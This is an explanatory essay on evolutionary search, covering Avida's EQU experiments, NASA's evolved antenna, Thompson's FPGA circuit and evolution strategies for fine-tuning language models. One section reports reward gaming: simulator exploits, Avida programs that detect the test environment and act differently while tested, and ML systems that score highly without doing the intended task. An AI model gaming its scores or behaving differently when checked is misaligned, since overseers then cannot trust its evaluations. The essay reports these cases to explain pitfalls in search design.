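EQU compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever they agree. The only logic operation in the instruction set is "nand", which gives a 0 where both inputs are 1 and a 1 everywhere else. EQU takes at least five of these operations, more than any other function on the list. For A = 1100 and B = 1010, one way of doing it is:

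| Step | Operation | Result | Function computed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A nand B | 0111 | NAND |
| 2 | A nand step 1 | 1011 | OR_N |
| 3 | B nand step 1 | 1101 | OR_N |
| 4 | step 2 nand step 3 | 0110 | XOR |
| 5 | step 4 nand step 4 | 1001 | EQU |

A working program also needs instructions to read the inputs, move intermediate results and output the answer. The shortest program Lenski and colleagues could write by hand had 19 instructions and couldn't copy itself.

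They started each run with 3,600 identical programs of 50 instructions, which could copy themselves but compute nothing. Fifteen of the instructions did the copying and the other 35 were blanks. A run lasted long enough for 15,873 generations at the ancestor's speed. The full set of runs was:

| Functions rewarded | Runs | Runs that reached EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 360 | 124 (34%) |
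| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

Lenski and colleagues traced one successful line of descent in detail. EQU appeared after about 4,360 generations, measured at the ancestor's speed, and the genome had changed in 111 of the generations on that line. Of these changes, 45 raised fitness, 48 had no effect and 18 lowered it. The first program to compute EQU had 60 instructions. Replacing any one of 35 of these with a blank destroyed the function, and 22 of the 35 also contributed to simpler functions. The 23 successful runs followed no standard route to EQU, which appeared after anywhere from 51 to 721 changes.

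The mutation just before EQU on that line removed the ability to compute NAND and cut fitness by more than half, and only two programs ever had that genotype. But when Lenski and colleagues reversed it in the program that first computed EQU, the program could no longer compute EQU. The line had crossed a fitness valley because the second mutation arose before the carriers of the first died out. Unlike in the SSWM model, this did not require most of the population to lose fitness. Three of the 23 successful runs depended on a harmful mutation of this kind.

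Ofria later repeated the experiment with a limited supply of numbers for the programs to work on, so that the reward for each function fell as more programs used it. All the runs then reached EQU, in about a fifth of the time, according to Zimmer (2005). Ofria suspected that the scarcity helped by letting several kinds of program coexist. On R1, by contrast, hitchhiking removed variation from the genetic algorithm's population.

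### Whether the rewards contained the answer

Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to object that they had "stacked the deck" by choosing a function that can be built from simpler, useful ones. They replied that this is what evolutionary theory requires, and that EQU never evolved when the simpler functions were not rewarded. Zimmer reports that creationists repeatedly downloaded the software to look for a fatal flaw but found only minor glitches. In 2026 Science and Culture Today still argued that Avida succeeds because it receives information from outside.

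The critics have a point about the rewards. Every intermediate result in the five-step calculation above is a rewarded function, and the rewards grow with the number of nand operations a function needs. A population that moves towards EQU along this route therefore receives larger rewards at almost every stage. If it had to find the whole of EQU at once, the problem would resemble a Royal Road function with a single long block. The results of the runs that rewarded only EQU were consistent with this, even though those runs tested more genotypes than the others, an average of 21.5 million compared with 12.2 million.

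However, the reward table lists only the outputs that earn rewards, not the instructions that produce them. The 23 successful programs needed between 17 and 43 instructions for EQU, and they computed it in widely different ways. The 360 partial runs also show that the result did not depend on one carefully placed simpler reward. They cover all 36 ways of removing one or two of the eight simpler rewards, with ten runs for each, and at least one run in every set of ten reached EQU. This includes the sets with no reward for XOR, the last step before EQU in the calculation above.

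Lenski and colleagues tried removing either two or all eight of the simpler rewards, but nothing in between, so it is unclear how thinly spread the rewards can be before EQU becomes practically unreachable. Zero successes in 50 runs is also compatible with a success rate of up to about 6% per run. No experiment in Avida can show how often natural environments reward the intermediate stages of a complex feature. The citrate change is more relevant to that question, since no researcher set a value for using citrate. If Minnich and colleagues are right, each stage of the change was useful, though there were only a few stages and the first began with a gene that already worked.

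### Generations and copies per day

Ofria and Wilke report that Avida runs 10,000 programs through 20,000 generations a day on a then-modern desktop computer, or about one generation every four seconds. At this speed, the computer makes 200 million copies a day. The bacteria need more than eight years to go through 20,000 generations.

Moreno, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Trackable Agent-based Evolution Models at Wafer Scale*, compare Avida's 10,000 programs with an effective population of 30 million bacteria and conclude that the two systems make a similar number of copies per day. Biologists usually calculate the effective size in such experiments by multiplying the number of cells transferred by the number of doublings, so 30 million implies about 4.5 million cells at the start of the day and 450 million at the end. Each flask therefore produces roughly 450 million new cells a day.

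Much faster hardware now exists. *Trackable Island-model Genetic Algorithms at Wafer Scale* (2024) describes a test on 562,500 processors of a single very large chip made by Cerebras. The test ran at 17,688 generations per second, with 32 candidates on each processor. These candidates were far simpler than Avida's programs, since a mutation only raised or lowered a fitness value by a random amount.

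| | Bacteria, one flask | Avida, one desktop of the early 2000s | Simple candidates, one Cerebras chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generations per day | 6.6 | 20,000 | 1.5 billion |
| Population | 4.5 to 450 million | 10,000 | 18 million |
| Copies per day | 450 million | 200 million | 2.7 × 10^16 |

Avida is therefore about 3,000 times as fast as the flask in generations, but makes fewer than half as many copies a day. All twelve flasks together make about 5.4 billion copies a day, the same number as 27 of those desktops. The bacteria could also reproduce faster, because they spend most of each day without food. Moreno and colleagues note that *E. coli* can reach about 72 generations a day when it receives fresh food continuously. Avida would then be about 280 times as fast in generations.

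The 2003 study used a cluster of 64 Pentium III processors. Each run involved about 57 million births, assuming the programs copied themselves at the ancestor's speed throughout. The desktop in the table would take about seven hours to do the same work. By a similar count, the flask that evolved citrate use had produced around 2 trillion cells by the time the trait appeared. The two systems differ in almost everything else, so this 40,000-fold difference doesn't measure how hard citrate use was to find compared with EQU.

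A much larger share of copies are mutants in Avida than in the flasks. At the mutation rates of the 2003 study, 200 million copies a day would include about 40 million mutants. In IFLScience's *The longest running evolution experiment has been going for 80000 generations*, researchers point out that most of a hypermutator's offspring have no mutations, even at 100 times the normal mutation rate. An ordinary cell must therefore average fewer than about 0.007 mutations per copy, which gives at most about 3 million mutants per flask per day. Most births in the flask produce no new variant, for the reasons that also slow natural evolution in the SSWM model.

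But copying a bacterium involves much more than copying an Avida program. The genome of *E. coli* has about 4.6 million DNA letters, while the ancestral program in the 2003 study had 50 instructions. If every program stayed at that length, one flask would copy about 200,000 times as many symbols per day as the desktop. Avida checks a program's output for nine functions and otherwise tests only how well the program copies itself. A bacterium has to take in food, build its proteins, repair its DNA and divide, and a fault in any of these can affect its growth. All of these tests happen at once in hundreds of millions of cells in a few millilitres of liquid, through physics and chemistry rather than a processor.

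Population size affects what evolution can produce and how soon. Moreno, Rodriguez Papa and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, but Verify*, note that digital evolution often achieves fast generations only with small populations, which makes it hard to study ecosystems of many species or the origin of multicellular life. They cite an estimate of 5 × 10^30 living cells on Earth, about as many as 10^22 of Lenski's flasks hold at the end of a day.

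## An evolved antenna and an evolved circuit

Avida tests a program by running it. Engineers who evolve hardware have to simulate each candidate or test it physically, which can take up nearly all of the search time. In the early 2000s, a team based at NASA's Ames Research Center evolved a satellite antenna in simulation. Adrian Thompson, of the University of Sussex, had evolved a circuit on a real chip in 1996.

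### A wire antenna as a list of commands

NASA's Space Technology 5 mission (ST5) launched three satellites, each about half a metre across, to measure how solar activity affects the Earth's magnetosphere. Each satellite had one antenna on top and one underneath. According to *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2003), each antenna had to weigh less than 165 g and fit into a cylinder about 15 cm high and 15 cm wide. It also had to transmit at 8.47 GHz, receive at 7.21 GHz and cover every direction between 40° and 80° from its axis.

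The team decided in advance that the antenna would have four identical wire arms, so the program evolved one arm and copied it into the other three quadrants. The genotype was a tree of drawing commands, which allowed the arm to branch. The command forward(length, radius) added a straight piece of wire, and rotate-x, rotate-y and rotate-z changed the direction of the next piece. For example, rotate-z(30°) followed by forward(1 cm, 0.032 cm) drew a wire 1 cm long at an angle of 30°, starting from the top of a short feed wire. A second genetic algorithm evolved arms without branches, and its genotype was a list of coordinates, with 12 numbers for an arm of four segments.

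The fitness function multiplied three penalties, so a lower score was better:

F = vswr × gain × outlier

- The first factor measures how much of the signal the antenna reflects back into its cable. Engineers express this as the voltage standing wave ratio (VSWR), which is 1 if nothing comes back. The requirements allowed up to 1.2 when transmitting and 1.5 when receiving. The program multiplied the two ratios, after adding an extra penalty of twice any excess over 1.15 and 1.25, respectively. It counted anything below 1.1 as 1.1.
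- The second factor concerns gain, which compares the signal in one direction with that of an ideal antenna that radiates equally in all directions. The requirement was at least 0 decibels. The program checked 792 directions, added up every shortfall below 0.5 decibels, and took 1 plus a tenth of the total.
- The third factor is 1 plus 0.1 for every direction in which the gain was below about zero.

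Suppose an antenna has ratios of 1.12 when transmitting and 1.35 when receiving, and a gain of −0.5 decibels in ten directions. The receiving ratio becomes 1.35 + 2 × 0.10 = 1.55. The ten shortfalls of 1 decibel make the second factor 2, and the ten weak directions make the third factor 2. The score is 1.12 × 1.55 × 2 × 2, or about 6.9, while the best possible score is 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21. Because the score falls a little whenever any one of the 792 directions improves, selection can favour many small steps.

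A standard electromagnetic simulator calculated the ratios and gains. The team set stricter targets than the mission did, to leave room for errors in the simulation. For the branching antennas, the program also simulated each design several times with small random changes to the angles and wire thicknesses, and kept only the worst score. A design that worked only with perfectly placed wires would score badly.

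The branching algorithm had a population of 200. The other algorithm had a population of 50 and stopped after at most 100 generations, so one run scored no more than 5,000 antennas. The project ran on 35 networked PCs, and the initial design took about ten hours, according to a NASA press release carried by SpaceNews.

### Comparison with the contractor's antenna

Lohn and colleagues built the best antenna from each algorithm. The branching antenna met the gain requirement in a test chamber. Its measured VSWR was slightly too high, which they attributed to a mismatch with the test equipment. The mission's contractor had designed an antenna conventionally, using four wires wound into a helix. That antenna didn't strictly meet the written requirement for gain, but the mission managers accepted it because they preferred a strong signal at angles near 90° from the axis.

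The first evolved prototype took about three person-months to design and build, and the helix took five. Linden, Hornby and colleagues also compared pairs of antennas on a mock-up of the satellite. Efficiency was 38% with two helices, 80% with one helix and one evolved antenna, and 93% with two evolved antennas. Hornby, Lohn and Linden (2011), in *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, conclude that the evolved antennas outperformed the helix, although they had earlier called the two comparable. All these figures come from the team that evolved the antennas, and the contractor was aiming for a somewhat different pattern. Still, the evolved design seems to have been at least competitive and to have taken less work.

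During the first antenna's flight tests, NASA moved the mission to a much lower orbit. The antenna now also needed a gain of at least −5 decibels within 40° of its axis. The four-armed design couldn't provide this, because its symmetry leaves no signal along the axis. Linden and colleagues switched to a single arm without branches, since they had found branched antennas hard to build precisely. They also rewrote the fitness function to favour an even signal all the way round, because the satellites would spin about 40 times a minute.

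The new antenna was ready in less than a month, and on 22 March 2006 it became the first computer-evolved hardware to fly in space. If the computing again took about ten hours, most of that month was spent on other work. The engineers had to decide which antennas the encoding could represent and how to score them, and the computer searched only within those choices.

### A circuit for telling two tones apart

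In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) used a corner of 10 by 10 cells on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip made of small logic cells whose functions and connections software can change at any time. Eighteen bits configured each cell, so the genotype had 1,800 bits and the solution space contained 2^1,800 circuits, or about 10^542.

The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by putting out a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A clock to time the input would have made this easy, but Thompson allowed no clock and no parts outside the chip. A cell reacts in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the lower tone lasts more than 200,000 times as long. Many people thought that 100 cells couldn't tell the tones apart under these conditions.

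The population had 50 members. In each generation, the algorithm kept the best circuit unchanged and produced 49 others by crossover and mutation, flipping an average of 2.7 bits per genotype. To score a circuit, the computer loaded it onto the chip, played ten half-second bursts of tone in random order and compared the average output voltages for the two tones. An earlier version recorded only whether the output was above or below the threshold between a logical 0 and 1, and it failed. With average voltages, even a slight difference in output between the two tones counted toward the score. Thompson also had to calibrate the score so that circuits that merely passed their input to their output got zero, because the search otherwise got stuck on them.

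The best circuit in the first generation put out 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best one mostly copied the input. By generation 3,500, the output looked right apart from rare spikes, which disappeared by about generation 4,100. Thompson stopped the run at generation 5,000. The population had become genetically similar before fitness began to rise, so crossover probably contributed less here than it does on Jump, where crossover needs very different parents.

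Thompson then fixed the outputs of as many cells as possible at constant values without affecting the circuit's behaviour. Only 32 cells mattered, and some of these had no connected path to the output. Fixing one of them still disrupted the circuit badly. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. Designers of digital chips treat a cell as a switch that is either on or off, but the search had no such restriction and could use the transistors' full physical behaviour.

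The circuit was also sensitive to temperature because, without a clock, it could measure time only by the natural delays of its components, which change with temperature. During the experiment the chip stayed within about 5°C of 31°C, and the finished circuit worked throughout that range. It began to flicker on one tone when Thompson heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, and on the other when an open window cooled it to 23.5°C.

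Delays also vary from one piece of silicon to the next. When Thompson loaded the final population onto a different part of the same chip, the score of the best circuit fell by about 7%. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations, or about seven hours of testing, restored perfect performance. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that the circuit exploited manufacturing peculiarities of its particular chip. The 1996 experiment makes this plausible but doesn't test it directly, since Thompson moved the circuit only within one chip.

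### What an evaluation costs

The total time of a search is roughly

T = E × t / P

where E is the number of evaluations, t is the time for each, and P is the number that run at once. Thompson's search made 50 × 5,000 = 250,000 evaluations of five seconds each, one after another. That comes to 14.5 days, and the experiment took two to three weeks in all. Selection, crossover and loading the chip took almost no time, so a faster computer would hardly have helped.

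At this rate, the search tested 17,280 candidates a day. This is a tiny fraction of the number of new cells in one of Lenski's flasks, because the cells all grow at the same time, while Thompson had only one chip and had to test candidates one at a time.

Whether simulation saves time depends on what is being simulated. If the 35 PCs had scored a million antennas in ten hours, each antenna would have taken a PC about 1.3 seconds, far less time than building and measuring a real one, even if that took only a day. For the circuit, if a simulator advanced in steps of one nanosecond and calculated each step in a microsecond, which is optimistic for 100 interacting cells, five seconds of tones would take 5,000 seconds to simulate.

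| Search | Evaluations | Time for each | Total, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antenna, simulated | 5,000 | 1.3 seconds | 1.8 hours |
| Antenna, built and measured | 5,000 | 1 day | 14 years |
| Circuit, on the chip | 250,000 | 5 seconds | 14.5 days |
| Circuit, simulated | 250,000 | 83 minutes | 40 years |

These times are rough, but simulation is clearly much faster for the antenna and much slower for the circuit. Simulating a whole environment, in which one evaluation might be an animal's lifetime, would take even longer.

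A simpler simulation takes less time but is less accurate. The satellite was 13 to 15 wavelengths wide, which made the field around it slow to calculate, so Lohn and colleagues replaced it with an infinite flat metal surface during the search. They then checked the designs on a surface with the satellite's real size and shape. Thompson could have simulated the cells as ideal switches, but that would have left out the electrical effects that the evolved circuit used.

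Extra hardware can make the search faster or the evolved circuit more reliable. With ten chips testing different circuits at the same time, Thompson's search would have taken about a day and a half. Thompson instead proposed testing every circuit on about ten chips from separate batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. The search would be no faster, but a circuit that relied on the quirks of one chip would no longer get a high score.

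### High scores for useless designs

A search keeps designs that score well, even if they do so because of an error in the scoring. Suppose 10,000 designs are equally good, but each score contains a random error that follows a bell curve. The design with the highest score will typically be overrated by nearly four standard deviations of that error. If the error is systematic rather than random, selection can produce designs that benefit from it more with each generation.

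Sometimes the flaw is a missing requirement. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolved lens system that was twice as good as two designs an earlier study had considered probably optimal. It met every formal specification, but one lens was more than 20 metres thick. A size limit, like the cylinder the ST5 antenna had to fit inside, would have excluded it.

In other cases the simulator is at fault. In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop an aircraft when it lands on a carrier. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. They applied a force so large that the number no longer fitted in the computer's memory and rolled over to zero. The simulator then recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot and gave a perfect score, although the force would have been disastrous in reality.

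In an experiment with Avida, Charles Ofria tried to keep programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds rose anyway, because the test always supplied the same inputs and some programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. Ofria then made the inputs random, but this favored programs that performed the speed-raising tasks only some of the time, so a fraction of them passed the test. He finally solved the problem by measuring copying speeds in the main population instead and deleting any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

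The usual remedy is to look at what the winning designs do, correct the score or the simulator, and run the search again, but this doesn't always work. William Punch evolved arrangements of carbon atoms for a group of physicists, using the physicists' formula for the energy, and the search placed all the atoms at the same point. After the physicists ruled that out, the next results broke a different law of physics, and the physicists ended the collaboration. Engineers can reduce the risk in advance by varying the test conditions, as Thompson proposed for the chips and the NASA team did for the wires, and by testing the final design physically.

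Other search methods have this problem too, because any search that is good at raising a score will also be good at finding mistakes in the score. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 surprising results from across machine learning. In many of them, systems trained by methods other than evolution earned high scores without doing the intended task.

### Evolved hardware in 2025 and 2026

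Researchers still evolve circuits, as in *SPICEMixer* (2025) and *SPECS* (2026). *CircuitsDNA* (2026) reports a genetic algorithm for multipliers that save power by giving slightly inaccurate answers, with four settings for how much error to allow. These multipliers have only 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, so a computer can check them all when scoring a design. The experiment covered nine variants with 100 runs each, and each run took about 20 minutes on a server. That adds up to about 300 hours of computing, but the runs are independent, so many servers can share them.

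Seven of the nine evolved multipliers were smaller than an exact one, and every selected design stayed within its error limits at all four settings. Switching from the most accurate setting to the least accurate reduced power use by 10 to 17% on an image-recognition task. These savings are useful but modest, apply to a small component, and were estimated with design software rather than measured on finished chips.

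Larger circuits remain difficult to evolve. According to *Self-Organising Digital Circuits* (2026), researchers have evolved circuits and used evolution to repair faulty ones, but they have to run the full search again for every new circuit. Genotypes also get longer as circuits become more complex, so even moderately sized designs need a lot of computing. The paper proposes training a neural network once to configure the logic gates of each new circuit, so that most of the computing happens during training.

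## Evolving the weights of neural networks

Thompson's circuit had a genotype of 1,800 bits, whereas a large language model has billions of weights, the numbers by which a neural network multiplies its inputs and intermediate results. Evolutionary search can improve a list of weights that long, sometimes about as well as the gradient methods AI developers normally use, which calculate derivatives. But gradient methods produced today's general-purpose models, and researchers who evolve large language models start from weights that those methods have already found.

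### One step of an evolution strategy

Evolution strategies search lists of real numbers. In the version most often used for neural networks, each generation starts from a single list of weights, θ:

1. Make m copies of θ and add random noise to every weight. Copy i has the weights θ + σε_i, where ε_i is a list of random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and σ sets the size of the noise.
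2. Run each copy and record its score, F_i.
3. Move θ towards the noise that scored well:

θ ← θ + α × 1/(mσ) × Σ F_i ε_i

The learning rate α sets the size of the step. Programs usually subtract the average score from every F_i first, so that copies with below-average scores move θ away from them. All m copies influence the new θ, whereas a genetic algorithm keeps some candidates and discards the rest.

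Suppose a network has only two weights. Near their current values, the score rises by 10 for each unit added to the first weight and falls by 5 for each unit added to the second. These slopes form the gradient, (10, −5), which is the direction in which the score rises fastest. The program doesn't know the gradient, but with σ = 0.1 it might try four copies:

| Noise, ε | Change in score | Change ÷ σ × ε |
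|---|---|---|
| (1.0, 0.5) | +0.75 | (7.5, 3.75) |
| (−0.5, −1.0) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| (0.5, −1.5) | +1.25 | (6.25, −18.75) |
| (−1.0, 0.5) | −1.25 | (12.5, −6.25) |

The last column averages (6.6, −5.3), so the program correctly raises the first weight and lowers the second.

### How the error grows with the number of weights

Four copies were enough for two weights, but the estimate gets worse as the number of weights, d, increases. Suppose the score is a linear function with gradient g, and the program measures each score relative to that of the unchanged network. Each copy then contributes (g·ε)ε to the estimate, where g·ε is the sum of the products of matching entries. Bell-curve noise looks the same from every angle, so we can choose axes such that g lies along the first one. If |g| is the length of the gradient, the contribution is |g|ε₁ε:

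- Along the first axis, it is |g|ε₁², which has a mean of |g| and a variance of 2|g|².
- Along each of the other d − 1 axes, it is |g|ε₁ε_j, which has a mean of 0 and a variance of |g|².

The estimate is therefore right on average, and the variances add up to (d + 1)|g|². Averaging over m independent samples divides this by m:

expected squared error = (d + 1)/m × |g|²

| Weights | Samples | Squared error ÷ squared length of gradient | Typical error ÷ length of gradient |
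|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 33 | 5.8 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 1 billion | 30 | 33 million | 5,800 |
| 1 billion | 1 billion | 1 | 1 |
| 1 billion | 100 billion | 0.01 | 0.1 |

With a billion weights and 30 samples, the angle between the estimated direction and the true gradient is typically about 89.99 degrees.

### What backpropagation provides

Backpropagation calculates the derivative of the score with respect to every weight by working backward through the network's calculation. Suppose a network multiplies its input, 5, by a first weight of 2 to get an intermediate result of 10, then multiplies that by a second weight of 3 to get a score of 30. Adding 1 to the second weight would add 10 to the score. Adding 1 to the intermediate result would add 3 to the score. Adding 1 to the first weight would add 5 to the intermediate result, and therefore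 15 to the score. These derivatives reuse numbers that the program already has, so finding all of them takes only a small multiple of the computation needed to run the network once.

Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, estimate that leaving out backpropagation saves about two-thirds of the computation, which implies that an evaluation with backpropagation takes about three times as much computation as one without. For a network with a billion weights, backpropagation therefore provides a billion derivatives for about as much computation as three evaluations. An evolution strategy would need a billion evaluations to estimate the gradient with an error as large as the gradient itself.

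In practice, the gap is smaller than this. Developers calculate the gradient on a small random batch of examples, so it is noisy too. Backpropagation also needs a score that changes smoothly with the weights, and a game score or a mark of right or wrong doesn't. Reinforcement learning solves this by choosing the network's actions partly at random, then using backpropagation to make the actions in successful attempts more likely. This adds a lot more noise, so evolution strategies have mostly competed with reinforcement learning.

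### Walking robots and Atari games

Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI tested an evolution strategy on simulated robots and Atari video games. A simulated humanoid took about 11 hours to learn to walk on one machine with 18 processor cores, roughly as long as with reinforcement learning. With 80 machines and 1,440 cores, it took 10 minutes. The machines shared the seeds, or starting numbers, of their random number generators, so each could recreate the others' noise and had to send out only a score. In the usual gradient methods, each machine has to send a derivative for every weight.

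The evolution strategy trained networks on 51 Atari games, each for about an hour on 720 processors. Compared with published results for A3C, a reinforcement learning method trained for a day, it scored higher on 23 games and lower on 28. It used 1 billion frames of play, about three times A3C's 320 million, but about the same amount of computation. On six simpler robot tasks, it needed between 0.3 and 7.9 times as much simulated experience as TRPO, another reinforcement learning method.

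As with the rucksack, the encoding affected how well the search worked. In some games, adding noise to the weights tended to produce networks that took the same action whatever was on the screen, so their scores did little to guide the search. Salimans and colleagues solved this by rescaling the signals inside the network so that it responded more to small changes in the image.

Unlike an evolution strategy, which follows an estimate of the gradient, an ordinary genetic algorithm doesn't estimate one. *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a genetic algorithm could also train large networks. The population held about 1,000 networks with more than 4 million weights each. The best networks became parents, and the single best survived unchanged. Each child was a copy of one parent with random noise added, without crossover. The program could store each network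 in a few thousand bytes because it could rebuild the network from the random seeds of its successive mutations.

Such and colleagues ran the algorithm on 13 Atari games for a billion frames each. Each run lasted 348 to 1,834 generations, or roughly 350,000 to 1.8 million candidates. Training took about four hours on a desktop with 4 graphics processors (GPUs) and 48 cores, or one hour on 720 cores. A3C needed about four days, and DQN, which first made Atari games a standard test, took seven to ten days. The genetic algorithm beat each of DQN, A3C and the evolution strategy on six games.

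Some of these games were easier than that comparison suggests. On Skiing and Venture, the genetic algorithm beat DQN's final score in one generation. Purely random search beat DQN on 3 of the 13 games and A3C on 6, though the genetic algorithm always beat random search. The DQN scores also came from the original version of DQN, trained on only 200 million frames. The experiments still show that a genetic algorithm can evolve millions of weights, and that evolutionary search can train much faster if enough processors are available.

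### Fine-tuning language models with 30 candidates

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next word or word fragment in a text. Developers first pretrain it on a large amount of text and then fine-tune it for particular purposes, often by reinforcement learning. In one popular method, GRPO, the model generates several answers to the same question, and backpropagation makes the better-than-average answers more likely.

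In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used evolution strategies to fine-tune seven models of 0.5 to 8 billion weights, though few people had expected the method to work on models this large. They used a population of only 30, whereas earlier researchers had used 10,000 or more for much smaller networks. By the error formula, the error in a gradient estimated from 30 samples in 8 billion dimensions is about 16,000 times as long as the gradient itself.

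The main test was Countdown, in which the model has to reach a target number by arithmetic. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The evolution strategy raised the accuracy of one model with 3 billion weights from 10% to 60.5%, while the best reinforcement learning run reached 32.5%. Across all seven models, the evolution strategy raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with 21.4 for GRPO. Each method learned from the same number of scored answers.

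Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) did not find such a large advantage in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*. They used the same evolution strategy on two small models and four tasks, and GRPO did better in seven of the eight combinations. The difference was about four points or less in all but one. On Countdown, using the same Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, Qiu and colleagues measured 37.3% for the evolution strategy and 14.8% for GRPO, while Abdi and colleagues measured 53% and 56.4%. So much of the original advantage probably came from a weak GRPO baseline.

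Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, compared the two methods on a newer model with 4 billion weights. After 300 steps, the evolution strategy led on all four tasks by 1.5 to 5.2 points. Together, these results suggest that the two methods reach similar accuracy on narrow tasks. The evolution strategy did so after scoring only 300 × 30 = 9,000 candidates, which is still hard to reconcile with the error formula.

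### Populations of up to a million

A GPU is slow at scoring many large networks with different weights, because it has to move a separate set of billions of numbers for each one. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called EGGROLL that reduces this work. The weights in one layer of a network form a grid. If the grid is 4,096 by 4,096, changing every weight independently takes 16.8 million random numbers. EGGROLL instead draws 4,096 random numbers for the rows and 4,096 for the columns, 8,192 in total, and changes each weight by the product of its row and column numbers. The GPU can then multiply by the shared weights for the whole population at once and add a correction for each member, which takes little computation.

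This makes training a model with billions of weights more than a hundred times as fast when the population is large. Each member's noise has a very restricted shape, but the sum over many members doesn't. Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculated in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that the shortcut increases the sampling variance by only 0.098% for a grid of this width, if the score is locally close to linear.

With the same GPU and the same amount of time, EGGROLL trained a model with 1.5 billion weights to 35% accuracy on Countdown, while GRPO reached 23%. EGGROLL could generate 1,024 answers at once, compared with 64 for GRPO, and over the whole run it generated about 633,000 answers, compared with about 59,000. Sarkar and colleagues had chosen RWKV, a type of model that needs little memory per answer, which suits a large population. On transformers, the more common type, the two methods performed about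 equally well.

They also used evolution to train a small language model from scratch. It had six layers of width 256, used only 8-bit whole numbers, and learned to predict text one character at a time. With a population of 1,048,576, it reached 3.40 bits per byte, where lower is better and guessing randomly among all possible bytes would give 8. A transformer of the same depth and width reached 3.58 with backpropagation, but it used plain gradient descent rather than the refined versions that developers normally use. Evolution can therefore pretrain a language model, but even at this small size it took about 180 times as many GPU-hours as backpropagation.

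### Do only a few directions matter?

Qiu and colleagues couldn't explain why 30 candidates were enough, but suggested that fine-tuning a pretrained model might depend on only a few directions in the space of weights. Salimans and colleagues had made a similar point in 2017. If you give a network every input twice, it has twice as many weights but the problem is no harder, since only the sum of each pair of weights matters.

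The error formula is correct, but a large error in direction doesn't always do much harm. On a linear function, moving at right angles to the gradient leaves the score unchanged, so the average gain per step is the same as with the exact gradient. The errors do damage only where the score curves downward. Suppose it curves equally in r directions, including that of the gradient, and is flat in all the others. With small perturbations and the best step size, each step then gains on average

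1/(1 + (r + 1)/m)

times as much as a step with the exact gradient. The total number of weights doesn't appear in this formula. With 30 samples and r = 100, an evolution strategy gains about 23% as much per step. If r were a billion, it would gain about one 33-millionth as much. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) explains the success of small populations in the same way, and reports that the weights move 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every unit in a useful one.

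Hoy and colleagues tested part of this explanation. If nearly all directions are flat, the weights should mostly drift at random, and after T steps their distance from the start should be about

α × √(T × d/m)

With their settings of α = 0.00075, m = 30 and about 4 billion weights, this gives a distance of 87 after 100 steps and 173 after 400. They measured 87.3 and 173.0. With GRPO, the weights moved only 1.0 and 1.8 over the same training stages. When they gradually blended the weights of the two fine-tuned models, accuracy never collapsed, so most of the distance between the models had little effect on the tasks.

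These measurements show that most directions are nearly flat, but they don't show that only a few matter. The drift behaved as if about 96% of the dimensions were flat in one model and 102% in another. In a model with 4 billion weights, even 1% of the directions would be 40 million, so this method can't distinguish hundreds of relevant directions from millions. *Neural Thickets* (2026) summarises other evidence that the number is small. Aghajanyan and colleagues found that fine-tuning often succeeds within a small random subspace of the weights, and Morris and colleagues taught a model mathematical reasoning by changing only 13 numbers. Liang and colleagues found that a few directions account for most of the improvement in reward. The first two results show only that a few directions can be enough, and changes in the others might still do harm.

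Pretraining may be the reason so few directions are relevant. In Sarkar and colleagues' experiment, the model trained from scratch did much worse with a population of 2 than with large populations. This fits the explanation, but comparing the same model with and without pretraining would be a better test, and they didn't do that.

*Hyper-ES* (2026) concludes that applying evolution strategies directly to language models is ineffective and unstable, because random perturbations in billions of dimensions are nearly at right angles to any useful direction. It proposes searching a small space built from directions already known to improve the model. The geometry is right, but "ineffective" is too strong, since three research groups have used evolution strategies without this change to bring language models close to or above GRPO's performance.

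The need for even 30 candidates may come partly from how programs process the scores. They usually rescale each generation's scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With two candidates, the rescaled scores are always +1 and −1 unless they are tied, so a tiny difference has as much influence as a huge one. According to *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), turning off the rescaling kept a run with two candidates and right-or-wrong scores from collapsing. The paper doesn't claim that two candidates are always enough.

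### Forgetting earlier skills

A direction that is flat for one task may not be flat for another, so random drift could damage skills that the score doesn't measure. Abdi and colleagues trained a model on Countdown and also tested it on HellaSwag, a benchmark of common-sense reasoning. With the evolution strategy, Countdown accuracy stopped improving after about 200 steps, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling, eventually to about 10% below its best. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. They attributed the decline to the drift of the weights, which was about 1,000 times as large with the evolution strategy as with GRPO.

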